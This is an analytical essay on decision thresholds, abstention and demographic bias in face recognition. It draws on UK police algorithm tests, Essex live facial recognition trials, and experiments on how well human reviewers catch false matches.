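Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, noticed that a face recognition network gives similar templates to unrecognisable faces, whether because of blur, darkness or something covering the face. Two bad pictures of different people can therefore score highly against each other and produce a false match.

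Their recognisability test measures how far a template is from the centre of this cluster. If either picture in a pair is too close to the centre, the system answers "unsure" instead of "same" or "different". At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the test cut the share of true pairs that the system missed from 45% to 19%. Refusing to match poor pictures probably helps because it removes the worst false matches, which allows a lower threshold for everybody else.

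The experiment counted every unsure pair as a non-match. In practice, an "unsure" answer is useful only if it is handled differently from a non-match, for example by getting a new photograph. It can also stop an investigator from ruling out a suspect because of a picture that could not have matched anyone.

### Would a human do better?

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, whoever handles the case afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) argued that a model should also learn how good the human is at each kind of case, an approach they called learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave the deferral rule a simple form, in which the model defers when the human is more likely to be right about the case, and showed how to train a model to follow it.

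When a traveller's passport photograph is ten years old, the model's confidence may be 80%, while an officer who can ask questions and inspect the passport may be right 95% of the time, so deferring to the officer makes sense. With a blurred CCTV still, the model may be right 70% of the time and a human reviewer only 60%. Deferring would then make errors more likely, but 70% may also be too low to act on, in which case the system should give no name.

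To learn this, a model needs many cases in which people made a judgement and the true answer is known. Such records are scarce for real investigations. A model that has learned one team's strengths may also misjudge another team's.

Reviewer error also changes the cost rule. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a share a of different-person pairs and wrongly rejects a share b of same-person pairs, then

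cost of referring = 1 + 100 × a × (1 − p) + 5 × b × p

The table shows the result when a and b are equal.

| Reviewer's error rate | Reject below | Refer between | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.76 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.93 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 0.95 | Never | 0.95 |

The largest change is at the lower end. When p is 0.2, four out of five referred pairs show different people, and each gives the reviewer a chance to make a false match. With a 10% reviewer error rate, the average loss is 9.1 for referring a pair at this p and 1 for rejecting it. Sending weak candidates to a person is therefore cautious only if the reviewer rarely accepts a wrong one.

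The table assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on all pairs. They probably do worse on hard pairs, which are the ones a system refers to them, so an error rate measured on easy pairs would make the referral range too wide.

### Can anyone put a number on the harm?

Nobody can say exactly how many reviewer-minutes a wrongful arrest is worth, but the rule needs only ratios, and any threshold already implies one. If there is no reviewer, an owner who accepts matches only when they are more than 95% likely to be correct is treating a false match as 19 times as bad as a missed one. Stating the ratio lets other people challenge it.

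Disagreement about how bad each error is may also matter less than it seems. With a reliable reviewer, treating a false match as ten times as bad moves the accept threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 and leaves the reject threshold at 0.2. For cases where the losses from errors are unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes how to find the two thresholds by searching until the results satisfy set constraints. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) instead compares rules across all possible review costs, plotting each rule's avoidable loss against the cost of a review as a share of the loss it prevents.

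This defence has limits. Hu shows that assigning different weights to the harms can lead to the same thresholds, so the owner's values can be inferred from a threshold only under simplifying assumptions. The calculation also adds up harms to different people. The agency saves the reviewer's time, while the person wrongly matched is arrested. An agency that finds this trade unacceptable can require a review of every match, which amounts to refusing to weigh a false match against the reviewer's time.

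### The harm of saying nothing

A system that declines to give a name may let a culprit go free, and critics of strict thresholds can fairly object that this error also harms someone. The cost rule can account for that harm. Suppose the cost of missing a match in a murder case is set at 500 instead of 5. If the reviewer never errs, the threshold for referring a candidate falls to p = 0.002, but the accept threshold stays at 0.99. The seriousness of the crime justifies reviewing more weak candidates, but it does not justify naming them automatically.

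Without a reviewer, the same assumed harms lower the threshold for naming someone from 0.95 to 0.17, so the system would name people who are probably innocent. With a reviewer who has a 10% error rate, the threshold falls to 0.64, because the reviewer would wrongly reject one culprit in ten. Anyone who wants to justify a lower threshold by the harm of missing a culprit should therefore first ask whether better reviewers could find those culprits instead.

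A wrong name can also let the culprit go free, since investigators may stop looking. The harm of a false match then includes part of the harm of a miss, which raises the threshold again. How harmful a wrong name is depends on what officers do with it. If they only check an alibi, the harm of a false match might be set at 10, and a system with a reliable reviewer could pass on names above 0.9. If the name leads straight to an arrest, the harm value of 100 and the threshold of 0.99 are more appropriate, and may still be too low.

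## Does one threshold treat everyone alike?

A threshold works as intended only if the same score is equally strong evidence for everyone. Face recognition algorithms often don't meet this condition. If photos of different people tend to score higher in one group than in another, a single threshold produces more false matches in the first group. If photos of the same person tend to score lower in one group, the threshold misses more true matches in that group.

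### The test of the UK police algorithm

UK police use Cognitec's algorithm to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this algorithm on 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The laboratory filled a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was also in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not.

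Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right record first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it was almost perfect for every group. Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.90 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
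| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 0.6% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

At 0.8 the algorithm found about 99% of the enrolled people in every group. In searches for people who were not enrolled, it returned a false candidate 5.5% of the time for Black people and 0.04% for White people. At 0.9 it returned no false candidates, but it found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. The stricter threshold therefore removed the difference in false matches but created a difference in misses. Black women had the most false matches at 0.8, and Black men had the most misses at 0.9. False matches at 0.8 also varied by age, with an FPIR of 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

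On these pictures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The algorithm still found 97.4% of enrolled people, its overall FPIR was 0.2%, and the laboratory judged the remaining differences in false matches between groups not statistically significant. That last finding is only weakly reassuring, because the test included only 60 Black women. The photographs were also sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, unlike many CCTV stills.

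### What a candidate is worth

Suppose 5% of the people police search for are in the database and the system finds 90% of those, slightly fewer than in the test because real pictures are worse. For each group, the table covers 10,000 searches and uses the laboratory's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8.

| Group | Right candidates | False candidates | Chance that a returned candidate is right |
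|---|---|---|---|
| White | 450 | 4 | 99% |
| Asian | 450 | 380 | 54% |
| Black | 450 | 523 | 46% |
| Black women | 450 | 941 | 32% |

In every row, an officer would see a candidate scoring above 0.8. That candidate would almost certainly be the right person if the suspect were White, but would have slightly less than a 50% chance of being the right person if the suspect were Black. The gap narrows when more of the people searched for have records. If half of them do, the chance that the candidate is the right person is almost 100% for White suspects and 94% for Black suspects.

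The national database is about 100 times the size of the test database, and its mix of people is different. In the arrest figures for 2020 to 2022 that the National Physical Laboratory cites, White women made up 13% of arrests and Black women 1%. If the database had those proportions and every false match came from the person's own group, as most do, the formula for repeated comparisons would give an FPIR of about 8% for White women and 49% for Black women at a threshold of 0.8. This rough calculation suggests that the real ratio is smaller than the nearly 100 to 1 found in the test, and that false candidates are far more common for everyone than they were in the test.

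The harm of a false candidate falls on the person in the database, who may become a suspect. To see who would be affected, the laboratory weighted its searches to match the arrest figures. Asian men accounted for 7% of arrests but 19% of wrong top candidates with no threshold and 27% with a threshold of 0.7. White men accounted for 69% of arrests, 47% of wrong top candidates with no threshold and 29% with the threshold. The threshold made the shares more disproportionate to arrests, but it reduced the risk for everyone because only 13% of searches for people not in the database then returned a candidate. For Asian men, wrong top candidates fell from 19 per 100 such searches to between three and four.

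### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites council documents showing that the share of searches producing a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change a month later.

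The council and the Home Office would not tell the journalists which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a TPIR of over 99% at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the TPIR exceeded 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the large gaps in false matches appear.

The police case rests on the checks that follow a search. The algorithm only suggests possible matches. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match again, and both must look for other evidence before acting. By the cost rule, sending even unlikely candidates to a reviewer is worthwhile if the reviewer is reliable and a missed culprit does serious harm. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, so if the share producing a lead fell from 56% to 14%, another 10,500 searches a month would produce none. Any true matches lost this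 way would be suspects whom police might not find otherwise. According to the council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from these searches by November 2025.

Critics reply that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police time.

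Secrecy made the dispute worse. The Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 and ministers heard of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). The public report came out in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

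Human checks may reduce the number of people wrongly pursued, but they do not make the risk equal. An operator who receives far more false candidates for Black women than for White women has more chances to accept a false match for a Black woman. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results don't show how many false candidates operators would catch.

The strength of the police case depends on how many of the lost candidates were right, but the reported documents count only leads. On the laboratory's photographs, the algorithm lost about 7% of its true matches when the threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9. In police use, the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The difference suggests that police pictures are much worse than the test photographs, or that many of the lost candidates were wrong, and probably both. Forces could find out by following up a sample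 of the candidates that the higher threshold removed. Until somebody does, the fall in potential matches is not a measure of lost detections.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the firm Idemia. When the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers, it made no errors across a range of thresholds, so there were no gaps between groups within that range. Gaps appeared at thresholds outside the range. At a low threshold with an overall FPIR of 5%, the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for White men. At a high threshold where the algorithm found 95% of people overall, it found 90% of Black women and 98% of Asian men.

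When the Cognitec algorithm's overall false positive identification rate was 2.7%, its rate for Black people was more than 100 times its rate for White people. When Idemia's overall rate was 2%, its rates were 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for White people, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the algorithm missed nobody. The gap was smaller because Idemia's algorithm separated true matches from false ones better, which leaves less room for any threshold to treat groups differently.

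That separation may shrink in practice, because the real database is about 100 times larger and many pictures are blurred. In its *Summary* (2025) of this second test, the Home Office promises to base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and to monitor the results by group.

The Home Office first planned operational tests for early 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) gave 2027 as the year forces can begin adopting the new algorithm, and described it as proven to be "without bias". The evidence shows only that the algorithm had no gaps at suitable thresholds on good photographs.

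### When abstaining more widens the gap

Raising a threshold makes a system abstain more often, which can harm the groups with the most errors. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested models trained on five collections of images and text, letting them abstain on the cases they were least confident about. Average accuracy rose, but the gap between groups often grew, and some groups had higher error rates than before.

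In one task, a model had to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training photographs were women, so a model could learn to treat a man's face as a sign of dark hair. Such a model is confidently wrong about many blond men, and it has low confidence in many of its correct answers about them. When it abstains on low-confidence answers, it drops those correct answers before the confident mistakes.

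| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 1,000 cases | 100 (10%) | 600 (60%) |
| Errors after abstaining on the 400 least confident | 20 of 600 (3%) | 400 of 600 (67%) |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for many common patterns of confidence, abstaining helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and hurts one whose accuracy starts below it. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

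Later work looked for ways to avoid the problem. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proved that abstaining more helps every group if group membership adds no information about the right answer beyond what the model's internal features contain. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities*, let the system's owner limit how often it abstains for each group. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (2023) presents a method that chooses which cases to leave undecided so that the gap closes without any group losing accuracy. All three methods need data with group labels at some stage, and the second and third must either abstain more often for some groups or give up some accuracy gains.

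In the police test, abstaining more often removed the false matches for every group but shifted the inequality to coverage. The system stopped finding 13% of Black volunteers but only 2% of Asian ones. In a criminal search, this mostly spares the people the system misses. At a passport gate, the same gap would send more Black travellers to the queue for manual checks.

### Four remedies compared

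The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each group. On the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 0.80 for White people and 0.85 for Asian and Black people would give FPIRs of 0.04% for White people, 0.2% for Asian people and 0.6% for Black people, with TPIRs of 98.7%, 99.2% and 96.8% respectively. Compared with 0.80 for everyone, this cuts false matches among Black people by about nine-tenths but lowers their TPIR by 2.4 percentage points. Compared with 0.85 for everyone, it changes results only for White people, raising their TPIR by 1.8 points. None of the published thresholds gives Black people both rates as good as those for White people at 0.80, because the algorithm separates their true and false matches less well.

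Group thresholds also require someone to decide which group each person belongs to. A police force could use the ethnicity in the custody record, but discrimination law makes it hard to defend treating people differently by race. The categories are also coarse, so a single threshold for Black people would be too low for Black women and needlessly high for Black men.

Score normalisation corrects the score and keeps one threshold. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization*, sorted faces into clusters by the similarity of their templates, without using group labels. They then worked out which threshold each cluster would need to reach the same false match rate, and adjusted every score by the average difference:

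new score = score − ½ × [(tᵢ − t) + (tⱼ − t)]

Here t is the overall threshold, and tᵢ and tⱼ are the thresholds for the clusters of the two faces. If t is 0.80 and both faces come from clusters that need 0.86, a score of 0.83 becomes 0.77 and no longer counts as a match. Clusters can capture differences that official categories miss, such as the difference between Black women and Black men. However, the owner has to recalculate the cluster thresholds for every false match rate it might want.

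FairCal, a method by Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2022), also uses clusters, but it turns scores into probabilities. It fits a calibration curve for each cluster, using pairs with at least one face in that cluster. For a new pair, it averages the curves for the two faces' clusters, giving more weight to the cluster with more calibration pairs. On two collections of faces labelled by ethnicity, FairCal narrowed the gap in false match rates and improved accuracy without needing group labels or a retrained network. Brown and Russell's method applies the same idea without separate clusters by calibrating on the midpoint of two templates.

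Neither method adds information that the templates lack. If a network trained mostly on White faces gives similar templates to different Black women, calibration can show that a match between them is weak evidence, but it can't tell the women apart. Better training data might make their templates more distinct. NIST (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, found that many algorithms falsely matched East Asian faces more often than White ones, while some algorithms developed in China did not. This fits the idea that training data matters but doesn't prove it, because developers also differ in other ways.

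Training sets are also hard to balance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that developers collect millions of pictures from the internet without knowing who is in them. It adds that researchers don't yet know which facial features cause the gaps, though possibilities include skin tone and face shape. The federation expects better data to reduce bias in the near term but not eliminate it.

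An agency that buys its software would probably do best to choose an algorithm that tells people apart well in every group, then calibrate or normalise it on pictures like the agency's own, and use group thresholds as a diagnostic. If the groups would need very different thresholds, a single threshold treats them unequally.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A fair system might be expected to meet two conditions. A returned candidate should be equally likely to be right whichever group the person belongs to, and the error rates should be the same for each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that the two generally can't hold together, using a formula that applies to searches if the system never returns the wrong person for someone who is enrolled:

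FPIR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − v) / v × TPIR

π is the share of the people searched for who are in the database, and v is the chance that a returned candidate is right. Suppose π is 50% for one group and 10% for another, perhaps because police have arrested and photographed more of the first group. If the TPIR is 90% for both groups, a v of 95% requires an FPIR of 4.7% for the first group and 0.5% for the second. If the FPIR is instead 4.7% for both, a returned candidate is right 95% of the time in the first group and 68% in the second.

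Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibrated probabilities. The conflict disappears only if π, the share of same-person pairs, is the same for every group or the system makes no errors. Sets of test photographs often have the same π for every group, which hides the conflict until someone uses the system on real cases.

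A likelihood ratio avoids part of the difficulty because it leaves out π. If the system separates true from false matches equally well in both groups, the ratio can be calibrated while the error rates are equal. The chance that a candidate is right will still differ between the groups. For police searches, equal and low false positive rates seem the better aim, since they limit how often an innocent person becomes a suspect. The system can then report how much weight each candidate deserves.

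### Live cameras in Essex

Essex Police found a different kind of gap in its live facial recognition system, which uses cameras on a van to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. University of Cambridge researchers commissioned by the force tested the system by having 188 actors walk past the cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants who were on the watchlist than others, and more likely to identify men than women. At the threshold in use, 55, it identified 50.7% of the people on the list, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

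False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. If three had been Black, the equivalent figure would be 17%, so the finding is a warning sign but can't reliably show how large any disparity is. The force stopped its deployments.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers the same software. The laboratory ran it on video of its 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of them, including 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The much higher overall rate is probably due to easier conditions, because the days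 were bright and the laboratory had asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The TPIR varied more with the place and date of filming, from 84% to 93%, than with ethnicity and gender. More Black volunteers attended on the best day than on the others, which explains part of their higher TPIR.

False alerts showed the opposite disadvantage. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 180,000, the FPIR was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White people. The laboratory scaled these rates to realistic watchlists and compared them with a national guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. At this threshold, the rate for Black women would be about one in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000, which fails the guideline, and one in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800, which meets it. A threshold that is acceptable for one watchlist can therefore be unfair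 for a longer one.

At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no significant gap in false alerts between groups, but it had only seven false alerts to analyse, from three people. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women is about one in 1,200, which is barely within the guideline, and the margin of error is as large as the estimate. The test was too small to distinguish an equal system from a moderately unequal one.

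Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force chose its threshold. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised against a threshold below 50 unless the need was exceptional, and against one above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have found 1.7% more people on the list but raised false alarms by 0.23%, and Taylor thought this was not necessarily worthwhile. The force chose 55, the setting it had used before. It also revised its procedures, and the supplier says it has reduced the disparity in the software.

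The force says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark that the four-in-six figure was "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

Essex Police has since resumed live facial recognition, and its 22 deployments produced 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. We can learn little from these figures about the gap that led to the pause, because nobody counts the people on the watchlist who walk past without an alert. Only another test with known faces can show whether the system still finds Black people more often than others.

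## Can human reviewers catch false matches?

A police force that keeps its threshold low relies on human reviewers to reject false candidates. In laboratory experiments, reviewers reject most false matches when they see one pair of good photographs at a time. They do much worse with candidate lists, and knowing the software's result makes them more likely to agree with it.

### The mistakes that software makes

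Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on false matches from four commercial algorithms. To find these, they compared passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people and sorted the pairs showing different people into three bands, according to how strict a threshold each pair would pass. They took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs from each band. Each volunteer judged nine false matches and three same-person pairs from one algorithm. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different people".

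| Strictness of the threshold (false match rate) | False matches that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

The middle figure can be calculated from the published measures of sensitivity and bias. Reviewers caught about 91% of the false matches in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest, so the share they accepted more than doubled, from about 9% to 21%. The paper's discussion incorrectly says that detection fell by more than half.

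A stricter threshold removes the false matches between people the algorithm can most easily tell apart, so those that remain are between people who look very alike. Reviewers find these hard too, because the faces that look alike to people are partly the same ones that algorithms score as similar. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked 111 people to rate the similarity of face pairs and compared the ratings with an algorithm's scores. The correlation was about 0.5 for same-person pairs and weaker for different-person pairs, though there were only 16 of those. Review can work because this overlap is only partial, and a reviewer who saw faces exactly as the algorithm does could not correct it.

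Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human oversight less effective. Reviewers do catch a smaller share of false matches at strict settings, but they also receive far fewer of them. The table applies the results to a million comparisons between strangers. The experiment did not cover false matches beyond the strictest band, and the table assumes that reviewers accept all of these.

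| False match rate of the threshold | False matches sent for review | False matches left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 89 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 3 |

The strict threshold still leaves the fewest errors, but an agency that tests its reviewers at a loose threshold will overestimate how many errors they catch at a strict one.

Reviewers also recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs, which were hard because they were the lowest-scoring true pairs above the strictest threshold. Both kinds of error narrow the range in which the cost rule favours referring a pair to a reviewer. With the same costs as before, referral to a perfect reviewer was worthwhile when the chance of a match was between 0.20 and 0.99. With reviewers who accept 21% of false matches and reject 33% of true ones, the range is only about 0.90 to 0.97.

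The four algorithms were about equally accurate, each missing at most 1% of true matches at every setting, but their false matches were not equally easy to catch. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on more of the same facial features as people do. If so, an agency might be better off buying the algorithm whose mistakes are more obvious to people. But each figure comes from only three face pairs, so one unusually similar pair could explain much of the gap. An agency would need to test many more pairs before choosing on this basis.

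The conditions were also easier than in most police work. The photographs were sharp and frontal, and a police database would contain closer lookalikes than a collection of about 2,090 people. The volunteers saw one pair at a time, without the algorithm's score or verdict. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different", and so to accept fewer false matches and reject more true ones.

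### Choosing from a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task that passport offices use to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and listed the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant, which for adults was taken almost ten years earlier on average. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

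| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Time pressure does not explain the low scores. In a separate experiment without a time limit, 36 students were right on 45% of lists for adult applicants and 39% of lists for children.

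Checking a list of candidates is harder than checking a single pair, partly because it offers more chances to make a mistake. Someone who wrongly accepts 8.5% of single pairs would accept at least one of eight strangers about half the time, if each judgement were independent. This is a rough guide, since people looking at a list also compare the candidates with one another. The software also makes the task harder by picking the closest lookalikes from a million faces. White and colleagues conclude that searching enormous databases puts a burden on the person who checks the results.

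The lists were slightly easier when the applicant was not Caucasian, with 52% correct answers against 48% for Caucasian applicants. The researchers, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that the software may have found closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian. If so, reviewers will face their hardest lists for whichever group has the most records in a database.

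### Does training or talent help?

The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day but did no better than students, and their accuracy was unrelated to their years of service. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers who compared live people with photo cards accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. In a separate test, they also did no better than students.

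The specialist examiners overlooked the applicant as often as the other groups did, but they picked a wrong face less often. Avoiding wrong picks is the more useful skill when a false match does more harm than a missed one. But the experiment included only seven examiners, and it can't show whether their training made them better. The passport office did not formally select examiners for their ability, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it.

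Some training seems to work. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which beginners improved after learning to compare specific facial features. White and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback on answers improved accuracy, but they also note that some recommended training methods have failed in tests.

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites earlier studies which found that they are better than most people at telling faces apart and, in hard tasks, require a closer resemblance before declaring a match. Both traits should help them reject false matches. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional examiners and super-recognisers do better than novices on average, but a few novices do better than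 some experts.

A reviewer's individual ability can matter more than their job title. In the passport experiment, staff scored between 20% and 85%. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing reviewers by testing them on the task they will do, and such tests would be cheap. None of these experiments compared super-recognisers with examiners on false matches produced by current algorithms, so they don't show which group an agency should prefer.

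### When reviewers know the verdict

A reviewer usually knows that the software has already found a match. Howard and colleagues tested how this knowledge affects volunteers judging 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from a computer or from another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for some volunteers and "different people" for others, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

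| Label | Different-person pairs accepted | Same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before a volunteer answered "same", but did not make the volunteers noticeably worse at telling faces apart. Labels had the same effect whether they came from a person or a computer, although 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement and only 8% said they distrusted a computer's.

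The tendency to go along with a machine's output is called automation bias. The volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues saw no machine verdict, so the results are probably too optimistic for real work. If a "same person" label raised false acceptances in the same proportion as in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, the 21% rate in the strictest band would rise to about 28%.

Telling people to ignore the verdict does not solve the problem. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), the labels shown to participants were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20%, and "unresolved" for the rest. Participants did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when the researchers told them to ignore it. The verdict may also influence people more when the faces are hard to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition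 algorithm decisions* (2022), people's answers moved further towards the algorithm's when surgical masks covered part of the faces. Blurred CCTV stills might have a similar effect, but the study did not test them.

People still do better on average when they see an accurate system's verdict. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged each pair alone, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it rose most when they had only two seconds to look.

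When the system was wrong about a pair, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 31% relative to their starting level if they had ten seconds to look, and by about 45% if they had two or five seconds. These figures are imprecise because the system made only two errors in each time condition.

On average, the participants would have done better by copying the system every time. Five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, which Mueller and colleagues summarise, had the same outcome. People missed the software's errors and also overturned many of its correct decisions. In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), the average participant again did worse than the system alone, although a relatively skilled subgroup did better with its help.

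Average accuracy is the wrong measure of human review when one kind of error does far more harm than the other, though these results are sometimes used to argue against review. A reviewer who rejects 79% of false matches and 33% of true ones could easily lower the system's overall accuracy while sparing most of the people it wrongly identifies. The drawback is that many correct matches go unused.

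### When impostors are rare

Almost everyone at a passport gate presents their own passport, whereas most experiments use equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs of faces. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They showed 78 people sets of pairs of faces in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches, together with an algorithm's verdicts. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. Kokje and colleagues note that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right, which may explain the difference. The 2026 study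 was also a weak test of this effect, because it used different faces in each set and included only four mismatches in the 10% set and two in the 5% set.

In the experiments, people got used to the common answer, but the number of impostors this let through differed between experiments. In a search for passport fraud, true matches are rare because perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent, so reviewers may become too ready to answer "no match" and overlook the fraudster.

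The same reasoning suggests a problem with strict thresholds in police searches. If nearly every candidate above the threshold is right, reviewers will not expect the few false ones and will find them hard to recognise. None of these experiments tested the two effects together.

### Averaging independent judgements

Phillips and colleagues studied a different way to combine people and software. Each person rates a pair of faces without seeing the software's score. A formula then converts the score to the person's scale and averages it with the person's rating. Suppose people rate pairs from 1 (sure they show the same person) to 5 (sure they show different people), and the software's scores are distances from 0.2 (most similar) to 1.0 (least similar). A distance of 0.8 is three-quarters of the way along the software's range, which corresponds to a 4. If the person rated the pair 2, the average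 is 3, the middle of the scale.

The researchers applied this to existing answers from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners, on 84 pairs of faces. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair is rated closer to "same" than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The software, a neural network from 2015, scored 0.947.

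Averaging worked best when the person and the software were about equally accurate, because each could then correct some of the other's errors. A much less accurate rater mostly adds noise, because a plain average weights both ratings equally. On this test, people could score up to 0.092 below the software and still improve the result.

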